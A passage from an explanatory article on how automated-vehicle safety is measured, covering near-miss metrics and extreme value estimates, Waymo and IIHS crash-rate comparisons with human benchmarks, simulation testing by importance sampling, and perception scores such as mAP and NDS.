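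Arora and Li illustrate the measure with a motorway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area that had a crash about every six weeks for a decade. Its rate of hard braking was some 70 times the average for Californian freeways, so the braking data would have identified it without ten years of crash reports. But the California coefficient links a 70-fold increase in braking to only about 9 per cent more crashes. In the model, most of this site's risk comes from other features, such as the ramps. The effects of braking and ramps are hard to separate, because a badly placed ramp causes both braking and crashes.

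The study's averages also show that the ratio of crashes to hard-braking events differs by road type. On California's local roads, drivers braked hard ten times as often per mile as on controlled-access highways, but crashed one and a half times as often. That is roughly one reported crash per 4,000 hard-braking events on local roads and one per 600 on the highways.

Braking data is more plentiful than crash data. Li and colleagues observed hard braking on 18 times as many segments as had reported crashes. But the braking data came from September 2025 and the crashes from the years before, so the comparison can only pick up features that change slowly, such as road layout. The study found more crashes in places where people brake hard, but Arora and Li state that the results do not support conclusions about driving behaviour independent of location. The main limit for someone judging an automated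 vehicle is that the study did not test whether a driver or robotaxi that brakes hard more often also crashes more often.

### Estimating crashes from the worst near misses

A correlation study needs plenty of crashes. Extreme value theory is a way to estimate how often crashes happen from data that contain none. Engineers use the same mathematics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of yearly peaks. In traffic, it works like this:

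1. Divide the driving record into blocks, and take the lowest TTC in each block.
2. Reverse the sign, so that the most dangerous values are the largest. A near miss of 1.6 seconds becomes −1.6, and a crash is 0.
3. Fit a generalised extreme value distribution to these numbers.
4. Read off the probability that a block's value reaches 0.
5. Add up the probabilities over all blocks to get the expected number of crashes.

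The distribution in the third step is

*G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]<sup>−1/ξ</sup>}*

where *G(x)* is the probability that a block's worst value stays below *x*. The location *μ* says roughly where the worst values lie, the scale *σ* how widely they spread, and the shape *ξ* how quickly the tail thins out. The crash probability per block is 1 − *G*(0). The choice of this curve rests on a theorem: under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution approaches this form, whatever the original distribution was.

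With *μ* at −1.6, *σ* at 0.5 and the shape *ξ* at −0.2, the formula gives a crash probability of 0.6 per cent per block. The probability is 2.1 per cent if the shape is −0.1 and 0.002 per cent if it is −0.3. At −0.4 the curve ends at a TTC of 0.35 seconds, so the probability is zero. A small error in the shape can therefore change the crash probability a hundredfold, and the shape is the hardest of the three values to estimate from few near misses.

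In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) applied the method to Biscayne Boulevard in Miami, which they divided into 10 junctions and 18 one-way stretches of road. They used 11-second recordings made by self-driving test cars, which mainly show the traffic around those cars. They treated each encounter between two vehicles, or between a vehicle and a kerb or median, as one block. For every tenth of a second, they calculated a two-dimensional TTC, looking up to 3 seconds ahead. The model's location and scale parameters depended on factors such as closing speed, distance and lane width. Because some sites had few near misses, the model's estimates for each site also used data from other sites.

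The fitted shape parameter was always negative, so every curve has an end point. It averaged −0.68 for pairs of vehicles at junctions. Without the effects of speed, distance and other circumstances, the curve for these pairs ends at a TTC of about 1.1 seconds. The model therefore gives a crash a nonzero probability only where those circumstances, such as a high closing speed, move the curve far enough towards 0.

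Anis and colleagues held back 30 per cent of the blocks to test whether the model could identify the severe ones, those with a TTC below limits from 0.1 to 0.9 seconds. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen severe block a higher risk than a randomly chosen milder one. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.89 for pairs of vehicles between junctions and 0.82 at junctions. For encounters with kerbs and medians, it scored 0.79 and 0.75.

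These scores are good, but the test was easier than it looks because the model's inputs included the distance and closing speed at the moment of the lowest TTC, and TTC is essentially distance divided by closing speed. The model also predicted too many near misses at the most severe limits and too few at the milder ones. Since a crash lies beyond the most severe limit, the model's crash estimates may well be too high.

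The test used no crash data because the police records for the road did not locate crashes precisely enough to match them with the near misses. Anis and colleagues therefore describe their result as a measure of extreme conflict risk rather than a prediction of crash numbers. The result also applies only to difficult traffic, because the company that released the recordings had selected unusual and busy scenes.

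### Fifty-one metrics on the same trajectories

If several measures all track crash risk, they should at least rank situations in a similar order. Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* for one car following another on a straight road. They collected 33 metrics published between 1967 and 2022, which made 51 variants with different parameter values.

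The researchers used two sets of trajectories. One shows normal traffic on German motorways, with no collisions. The other contains 1,554 dangerous events from the US road safety regulator's closed-course tests of driver-assistance systems. Because the metrics have different units, the researchers compared how they rank moments by danger. For any two moments, each metric rates one as more dangerous or both as equal, and the agreement index is the share of pairs that two metrics rate the same way. For metrics that only return "safe" or "unsafe", it is the share of moments with the same verdict.

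The average agreement was 0.65, where 1 is complete agreement, and it varied widely between pairs of metrics. Safe-or-unsafe classifications agreed most in the dangerous events, at 0.92. Agreement was lowest, at 0.52, when the metrics ranked moments of normal motorway driving. Two metrics that ordered the moments at random, without ties, would score 0.5. Part of this disagreement is harmless, since two metrics count as disagreeing if one scores two moments equally and the other scores them slightly differently. But a competent driver spends nearly all their time in normal traffic, so an index would have to distinguish good driving from slightly worse driving there.

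The metrics also disagreed about which test car was the most dangerous:

| Measure | Car 1 | Car 4 | Car 5 | Car 6 | Car 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate (× 10<sup>−5</sup>) | 0 | 0 | 1.99 | 0.31 | 2.87 |
| Share of moments with TTC below 3 s | 3.8% | 15.3% | 20.3% | 5.4% | 16.5% |
| Share of moments unsafe under RSS (0.75 s response time) | 5.7% | 6.5% | 14.8% | 2.9% | 16.4% |
| Estimated chance of leaving the "almost safe" set of states (× 10<sup>−5</sup>) | 277 | 395 | 809 | 1,636 | 545 |

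Car 7 collided most often, and RSS also rates it worst. TTC puts Car 5 first, and the statistical measure in the last row puts Car 6 first. Car 4 never collided, but it had a short TTC almost as often as Car 7. Car 6 collided, yet RSS rates it the safest of the five. Tests of five cars in staged emergencies cannot establish which metric is best, but they show that a car's near-miss score can disagree with its collision record.

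Developers often support a new metric by showing that its results look sensible or match those of an established one. Singh and colleagues argue that such a match proves little when the established metrics disagree this much, because comparing the new metric with a different one could have given the opposite result.

### How researchers test newer measures

*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes FutureRisk, a measure that combines a formula with machine learning. The formula calculates the time a driver needs to stay safe by adding a reaction time, the closing speed divided by the available braking, and an allowance for uncertainty. With a reaction time of 1 second, a closing speed of 10 m/s and braking of 8 m/s², the total is 2.25 seconds before the allowance is added. A neural network adjusts the required time to the situation, but can at most halve or double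 it. A separate part of the network estimates when a collision or sharp evasive manoeuvre occurs. A final correction, also limited in size, completes the score, which runs from 0 to 1.

In the main test, the researchers scored 1,656 simulated 4-second drives and compared the scores with the simulator's record of collisions. FutureRisk had an AUC of 0.793. The best version of TTC reached 0.685, PET 0.667 and RSS 0.529, barely better than guessing.

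FutureRisk scores a drive after the event, using the whole 4 seconds, including any collision, so its score is not a forecast. Even a direct check for overlapping vehicle outlines reached an AUC of only about 0.65, because it missed many contacts that the simulator had recorded. The comparison therefore tests how well a measure recognises a collision in imperfect data, which RSS was not designed to do.

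A second data set had no collision record, so Luo and colleagues used the overlap check to create one. They acknowledge that this makes the test circular for methods built on the same check, one of which scored 0.990. FutureRisk's score of 0.827 is not fully independent either, because its training target also came from overlap.

Near misses are harder still to test, since nobody knows the true risk of a crash that didn't happen. The team used the strength of the hardest evasive braking or steering as a stand-in. FutureRisk had a rank correlation of 0.28 with it, where 1 is perfect, and RSS did better at 0.36. When the researchers removed the training signal for evasive manoeuvres, FutureRisk got better at recognising collisions, with the AUC rising to 0.821, but much worse at ranking near misses, with the correlation falling to 0.08.

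Luo and colleagues also compared four planners on 13 to 15 scenes each. FutureRisk and the collision rate ranked the same two planners safest but ranked the other two in opposite orders. The difference came almost entirely from one scene, in which a planner avoided contact within the 4 seconds but was closing on another vehicle 3.4 m away. That is a sensible reason to prefer a graded score, though one scene is little evidence about a planner. Luo and colleagues accept that fine-grained risk has no unique ground truth.

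Other studies have the same difficulty. In *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find dangerous scenes in large archives, using risk values from their own formula. Their AUC of 0.792 is almost identical to that of Luo and colleagues, but the two studies used different data and definitions of danger.

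### From human drivers to automated ones

Most of this evidence concerns human drivers, and automated vehicles have a different mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024 with the crash reports that US operators of automated vehicles must file. A language model sorted the written reports into the official crash types. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. The comparison covers only the mix of crashes, not how often they happen.

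Automated and human-driven vehicles differed most in rear-end crashes. In the more serious ones, the automated vehicle hit the car in front about once for every eight times that another car hit it from behind. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. In same-direction sideswipes, the automated vehicle was standing still in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for human-driven vehicles.

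The TTC to the car ahead therefore covers a type of crash that these vehicles rarely cause. The margin behind the vehicle matters more, and it depends on another driver's attention. Hard braking is ambiguous too. A person who brakes hard has often noticed something late, whereas an ADS may brake hard as a precaution or for a phantom object, and so endanger the car behind. Jang suggests that abrupt braking does not explain why others hit these vehicles, because in rear-end crashes they were no more likely than human-driven cars to be stationary at impact. But a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when another car hits it.

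Researchers would therefore have to remeasure the relation between near misses and crashes for each kind of ADS, and perhaps after major software updates. If the effect of hard braking differs tenfold between human drivers in Virginia and California, we have little reason to expect either state's figure to apply to robotaxis. Remeasuring is also difficult for a fleet that rarely crashes, because it provides few crashes to compare with its near misses. That same shortage of crashes was the reason for using near misses.

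Near-miss measures also depend on the source of the trajectories. Salah and colleagues point out that near-miss research has largely ignored errors in trajectories. If a tracking program confuses two cars, or loses one behind a lorry, it can produce a false near miss or hide a real one. When the ADS supplies the data, an object that it failed to detect has no TTC.

### Near misses and crashes as one process

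All these methods assume that near misses and crashes come from the same process, so that a crash is a near miss with no margin left. This is clearest in extreme value theory, whose theorem applies to repeated draws from one distribution. Correlations depend on a weaker assumption, that the number of crashes per near miss stays roughly constant. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) observes that almost all surrogate measures treat vehicles that pass closer together as nearer to a collision, and describes an "unexplained discontinuity" between near-crashes and real ones. It cites an estimate that distraction causes 30 per cent of police-reported crashes in the United States. In many near misses, a driver saw the danger and reacted. A distracted driver may not react, and so can crash in a situation that an attentive driver would have handled with seconds to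 spare.

An ADS can fail in the same abrupt way. Suppose a robotaxi detects every stationary car ahead and always brakes early enough to keep its TTC above 3 seconds. After a million such encounters, its record contains no close calls, and a curve fitted to that record would give a crash probability near zero. If the robotaxi then fails to detect an overturned lorry, it drives into the lorry at full speed. The estimate may have been right for encounters in which detection worked, but it doesn't account for detection failures, whether because the object is unfamiliar or because someone has deliberately deceived the sensors.

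## How are crash rates estimated on the road and in simulation?

Crash rates include crashes in which the vehicle never detected the object it hit, so they reflect detection failures that a record of near misses can leave out. But crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive a long way before its crash rate is reliable.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash. If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the probability of such a clean record is e<sup>−*rn*</sup>. Statisticians usually reject a rate if it would make the record less than 5 per cent likely. Solving e<sup>−*rn*</sup> = 0.05 gives *rn* = 3.0, so the highest rate still compatible with the record is

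*r<sub>max</sub> = 3 / n*

After a million miles without a crash, the 95 per cent upper bound on the crash rate is three crashes per million miles. The true rate may be much lower, but a million miles is too few to show that. The bound for the same distance is 4.7 after one crash, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles a fleet would need to drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance needed for 95% confidence, which is 275 million miles. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Injuries are much easier to study because they are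 more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet would need only 3.9 million miles without one.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they assume that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with 96 deaths, to measure that rate to within 20 per cent. Showing that a fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers takes 5 billion miles for an even chance of success and 11 billion for an 80 per cent chance. If the fleet is only 5 per cent safer, an 80 per cent chance takes 215 billion miles.

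*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of billions of miles rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This hardly affects the 5-billion-mile example, in which the fleet would have about 43 fatal events, but it matters more for a much safer vehicle. For a vehicle with 80 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 78 million miles, which must be too low because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles for an 87 per cent chance of showing the difference, which a large fleet can drive in a few years.

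All these figures assume that the crash rate stays constant. Waymo reported in an earlier release that it was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles take about 16 months, and the company will have changed its software many times by then. The human death rate also changes, and had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. The figures also assume that future miles will resemble those already driven. An attack could break that assumption, so a clean record puts no limit on the harm an attacker could cause.

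### Waymo's figures and their benchmark

Waymo publishes the most detailed crash figures of any robotaxi operator. Its latest figures, announced on 24 September (Waymo, 2026), cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

In the accompanying data from Waymo, its vehicles had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. Waymo's vehicles were in about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have been in about 1,023. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82 per cent less frequent, and crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95 per cent less frequent. The last figure is based on about 3 crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. An exact 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6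 to 8.8, so the reduction could be between about 85 and 99 per cent.

Nobody observed the 1,023 crashes. They come from a calculation with several steps:

1. Take police-reported crashes and total mileage from the counties where Waymo operates. Keep only passenger vehicles, and leave out freeways.
2. Count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. An American police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing a fleet with the rate per crash would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.
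3. For injury crashes, add those that drivers never reported. A federal estimate puts these at 32 per cent of the total, which multiplies the reported number by about 1.47.
4. Weight each part of the city by how much Waymo drives there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

Waymo's crash data in the comparison come from the reports that operators must file with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Waymo publishes the report numbers and its mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

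With 182 crashes, the reduction could vary by chance only between about 79 and 85 per cent, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about the benchmark. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for the advantage to disappear. Without the adjustment for unreported injuries, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

The reduction has also been stable. Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes at 170 million miles, and its June 2026 release gave the same figure at 220 million. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because each release includes all the earlier miles. A recent deterioration would therefore change the figure only slowly.

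### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study examined the federal crash reports for all operators from July 2021 to December 2024. It excluded duplicates, incidents off public roads, incidents that were not crashes and cases in which a person was driving, which left 736 crashes.

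One study removed minor crashes from the automated vehicles' record rather than estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report. The test for each crash was whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the vehicle had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. The study kept the 22 per cent of crashes for which the answer was "yes" or "maybe". These included 64 crashes of Waymo vehicles without a human driver over 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68 per cent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.25 to 0.40.

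The result depends heavily on this judgement, as a recalculation from the study's tables shows:

| Which Waymo crashes count | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers (4.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the sample without a human driver | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is an unfair comparison because it counts every Waymo crash, however minor, but only the human crashes reported to the police. Dividing the number of raw reports by the mileage gives a similar figure. The researchers checked their sorting against notes of police involvement in the reports, which appeared for 68 per cent of the "yes" crashes, 42 per cent of the "maybe" crashes and 16 per cent of the rest. This suggests that the sorting was sensible and, if anything, unfavourable to Waymo.

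The study found no fatal crashes. At the human rate of 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a fleet driving 50 million miles would average 1.1 such vehicles, and would have none about a third of the time. The upper bound of 3/*n* is 6 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate, so the absence of deaths is only weak evidence that the fleet's rate is lower. Even with 271 million miles, Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category rather than reporting them separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

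### Differences between cities

Injury crashes allow a more direct comparison of the two analyses. All rates are per million miles:

| Area | Waymo's analysis: Waymo | Waymo's analysis: human drivers | IIHS: Waymo | IIHS: human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.42 |
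| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's analysis also includes Atlanta and another year and a half of driving. It counts any alleged injury, whereas Teoh and colleagues left out crashes they thought nobody would have reported. Its rates are therefore about two and a half times as high for both autonomous and human drivers, but the two reductions are almost the same, at 82 and 81 per cent.

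The two analyses disagree about individual cities. San Francisco has the largest reduction of the four cities in Waymo's analysis (90 per cent) and the smallest in the IIHS analysis (76 per cent). Waymo's own rate varies little between cities, so most of the difference comes from the human benchmark. Multiplying the IIHS human rates by 1.47 to account for unreported injuries gives 1.96 for Phoenix and 2.54 for Los Angeles, close to Waymo's benchmarks. The same calculation gives 1.87 for San Francisco, and Waymo's benchmark there is more than three times that.

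Geography probably explains much of this gap. Teoh and colleagues used mileage for the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo drove mainly in the city of San Francisco during their study. Waymo's method gives more weight to the dense districts where its vehicles drive most. In principle, this matches Waymo's driving better, but it relies on a model of how risk varies within the city. The official mileage for human drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco also changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error, but Teoh and colleagues found that this did not alter their overall conclusion.

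For all reportable crashes, with or without injury, the IIHS found that Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but this estimate is based on two crashes in about half a million miles. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, which is too wide for a useful comparison.

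### Objections and replies

A common objection is that Waymo is assessing itself. The company told Claims Journal (2026) that the IIHS study confirms its earlier analysis. The IIHS study judged crashes independently, but its mileage data came from Waymo, and no national rule requires operators to report mileage. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers to write a checklist of good practice for such comparisons.

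Critics also say the average human driver is too easy a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that a crash rate below this average does not make a vehicle "safe". Waymo replies that the comparison is meant to show how its service affects present-day traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Even if leaving out impaired drivers halved the benchmark, Waymo's injury rate would be only 36 per cent of it. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by Di Lillo and colleagues at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent car models.

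Robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers their injury rate without any improvement in driving. Of the 64 vehicles in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside, and four-fifths of their crashes caused only property damage. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside and that its injury count includes people outside the vehicle. Since airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, empty seats can explain only a small part of the reduction.

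The comparisons between Waymo and human drivers only partly match driving conditions. Waymo's benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, and the cities in it have hardly any snow. In the IIHS data, 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage by time of day, nobody can tell whether Waymo's vehicles have more trouble at night or drive more then. Neither study supports conclusions about freeways or new cities.

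Waymo's crash count also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the robotaxi, for consistency with police records, which leave out vehicles that were not hit. If a robotaxi brakes for a phantom object, the crash counts if the car behind runs into it, but not if that car swerves into another lane and hits someone else.

Waymo's low crash rate is weak evidence about driverless cars in general, because other operators have published far less data. Teoh and colleagues identified 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 for Zoox, but could not calculate a rate for either because the companies had not published suitable mileage. Cruise's vehicle was probably the main contributor in 22 per cent of its crashes without a human driver, compared with 16 per cent for Waymo, but these shares don't measure how often each company's vehicles crash. *Credibility-Weighted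 Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) mentions a 2024 comparison by Chen and Shladover of Uber drivers, supervised test vehicles, Waymo and Cruise within San Francisco. That kind of comparison is no longer possible for Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023.

### What a good average can hide

Koopman and Widen object to judging safety by the net rate alone, because a fleet can have fewer crashes overall and still create particular risks that are unreasonable. If Waymo's vehicles had been in ten more injury crashes, all caused by one defect that made them miss stop signs, the total would be 192 instead of 182, and the reduction would be 81 per cent instead of 82. A regulator would probably demand a recall despite the small change in the overall rate.

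A fleet could also protect its passengers while putting people outside at greater risk. Breaking the crash rate down by type of road user helps to detect this, if there are enough crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 19 per cent more crashes with cyclists per mile for Waymo than for human drivers, but this was based on three crashes, and the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's larger data set shows 9 injury crashes involving cyclists, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 65, and 7 involving pedestrians, compared with 93. So far, the evidence suggests that Waymo has not shifted risk onto cyclists or pedestrians.

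Improvement varies by crash type. Waymo's injury crashes between vehicles at junctions are 96 per cent below the benchmark, but front-to-rear crashes are 48 per cent below it and make up almost half of the total. In the IIHS data, 15 of Waymo's reportable front-to-rear crashes involved only two vehicles, and in 13 of them the other driver hit the Waymo vehicle from behind. These categories describe who hit whom, but not whether the cause was perception, planning or another driver's mistake, so crashes caused by a perception defect could be spread across several categories.

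Waymo accepts that its crash comparison does not establish whether the vehicle is "safe enough". It judges that before each release using a safety case, a structured argument that no unreasonable risk remains. The crash record is then a check on that argument. It can show that the overall result is good, but it may take many miles to reveal an individual hazard missing from the argument.

### Testing before deployment

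Crash rates can be measured on the road only after the public has been exposed to the risk. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many driverless cars were on the road. Simulation is meant to provide an estimate earlier, but if the simulated traffic is as harmless as real traffic, crashes are just as rare in simulation.

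*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-part procedure for independent testers. The first part, the behavioural competency test, resembles a driving test. Testers pick a set of skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, and generate many versions of each situation. For the cut-in, they vary the initial gap and relative speed.

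The team used 11,701 real cut-ins to learn which combinations occur and how hard human drivers brake in them. They then sorted the combinations by the braking needed to avoid a collision. They dropped the trivial cases and those in which no driver could avoid a crash, and tested the dangerous ones more densely than the easy ones. The vehicle attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

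A vehicle that passes every case receives a certificate for that skill at a stated confidence level, such as 95 per cent. The confidence level depends on the assumption that a vehicle that passes one case will also pass similar ones. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues assume zero chance of a hidden failure near a passed case. The confidence level therefore measures how much of the range the tests cover, and a vehicle that fails erratically could still be certified.

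The second part, the driving intelligence test, estimates a crash rate. The vehicle drives whole laps through simulated city traffic. To make the traffic realistic, Liu and colleagues gave the other drivers human errors, such as briefly overlooking a neighbouring vehicle, and adjusted the frequency of these errors so that the simulation matched real crash statistics. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. A vehicle as safe as these drivers would crash about once in 330,000 miles, too rarely for efficient testing. So the simulator makes the other drivers behave dangerously far more often than real drivers do, and then corrects the estimated crash rate to account for this.

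### How importance sampling corrects the rate

The correction is a standard statistical method called importance sampling. Each simulated drive receives a weight:

*w = P / q*

Here *P* is the probability of what the other drivers did in natural traffic, and *q* is its probability in the simulator. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all drives that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of drives.

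Suppose a neighbouring car cuts in dangerously in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and the tested vehicle crashes in a tenth of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is then 1 crash per 100,000 encounters, so a tester would need 5 million encounters in natural traffic to see 50 crashes.

If the simulator instead makes the neighbour cut in during half of encounters, 1,000 encounters produce about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, because the simulator made cut-ins 5,000 times too common. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate and takes one five-thousandth of the driving.

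The method is unbiased as long as everything that could lead to a crash has some chance of occurring in the simulator. But it is efficient only for dangers that the simulator is set up to make more common. In this example, encounters without a cut-in have a weight of about 2. If one of them ended in a crash, the estimate would jump to about 0.002, or 200 times the earlier figure. If the vehicle can crash without a cut-in, but does so too rarely for a crash to appear in 1,000 encounters, the estimate will not include that risk.

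It therefore matters how well the simulator chooses which actions to make more likely. At each step, Liu and colleagues score each possible action of every nearby driver by multiplying its probability in real traffic by the probability that it causes a crash. The simulator then makes dangerous actions more likely for the driver with the highest score, while the others behave naturally. Over a whole drive, the weights of the individual steps multiply. To estimate the probability of a crash, the simulator uses a model of a *human* driver in place of the tested vehicle, because the testers don't know the vehicle's inner workings. The simulator can therefore make situations that are hard for people more common, but nothing in this method specifically does the same for situations that are hard only for software.

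### Results for an open-source system

The team tested the procedure on Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS, and reported the results in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). The system passed 6 of 14 skills. It hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79 per cent of attempts and an oncoming vehicle that strayed into its lane in 71 per cent. It also failed the unprotected left turn, but collided in fewer than 3 per cent of those attempts. A pass or fail verdict does not show how much these failures differ, so the collision percentages are worth reading too.

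In about 3,500 simulated laps, the estimated crash rate was 3.01 per *thousand* miles, about a thousand times that of human drivers. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because the simulator registers contacts below 5 miles per hour, many of which a human driver would never report. Such underreporting could explain a factor of two or three, but nowhere near a factor of a thousand.

The laps also revealed faults that nobody was looking for. The system sometimes got stuck in a roundabout after replanning its path around another car. It also stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights. The Autoware developers fixed the roundabout fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

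On a test track, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 passed all ten cases the team tried, five for each of two skills. The team presents this as a demonstration that the method works with real vehicles. Even if the cases had been a random sample, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

The Tesla used its own cameras, but Autoware's crash rate excludes perception errors. Liu and colleagues bypassed the perception software and gave the planner the true positions of all objects, both in simulation and on the track. This fits their definition of behavioural safety, which concerns the decisions of a vehicle functioning without errors. They call the simulated surroundings "naturalistic and adversarial", where "adversarial" refers to traffic, such as drivers who cut in or run red lights. The rate of 3.01 crashes per thousand miles therefore doesn't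 show how many more crashes would happen if the vehicle relied on its own perception.

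## Does accurate perception mean safe driving?

Developers usually test perception separately from the rest of the driving system. They run it on recorded drives in which people have labelled the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and count how often the output matches the labels.

### Precision, recall and average precision

A detection that matches a labelled object is a true positive (TP). A phantom is a false positive (FP), and a missed object is a false negative (FN). Two ratios summarise the counts:

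*precision = TP / (TP + FP)*  and  *recall = TP / (TP + FN)*

Precision is the share of detections that match real objects, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) notes that UL 4600 requires developers to support their claims about perception with at least the false negative and false positive rates.

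The counts depend on how a benchmark defines a match. Many benchmarks require the predicted box and the true box to overlap by 50 or 70 per cent of their combined area or volume. The nuScenes benchmark, a set of 1,000 short drives recorded in Boston and Singapore, instead measures the distance between the centres of the boxes and averages the results over four distance limits from 0.5 to 4 m. With a limit of 2 m, a car placed 2.1 m from its true position counts as missed, although a planner might still produce a safe path despite the error.

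The user also chooses the lowest confidence score at which a detection counts. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more real objects but also reports more phantoms. Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds by measuring the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose a test contains four pedestrians. The detector's four detections, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, and it misses the fourth pedestrian. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, and 0.75 from there to a recall of 0.75, so AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all object classes.

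Suppose a test has ten cars and ten pedestrians. One detector misses only a parked car 50 m away, well off the vehicle's route. Another misses only a pedestrian 10 m ahead. Each has an AP of 0.9 for one class and 1 for the other, so both have an mAP of 0.95. If the test had 100 cars and still ten pedestrians, missing the pedestrian would lower the mAP ten times as much as missing the car, but only because pedestrians were rarer in the data.

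The nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds five measures of how well the detector describes the objects it does find:

*NDS = [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))] / 10*

The five errors cover position (in metres), size, orientation (in radians), speed (in m/s) and attributes, such as whether a car is parked or moving. A missed object has no estimated position or speed to check, so it lowers only the mAP half of the score. If the two detectors in the example make no other mistakes, both score 0.975.

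Researchers have complained since at least 2020 that such scores treat a nearby pedestrian and a distant object alike (*A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving*). They still use the scores. *GraphBEV++* (2026) and *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway roadworks, both report mAP and NDS. *WorkIng* has no attribute labels and computes NDS from mAP and only three of the five errors, so its NDS values are not directly comparable with the original score.

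### Do better detectors drive better?

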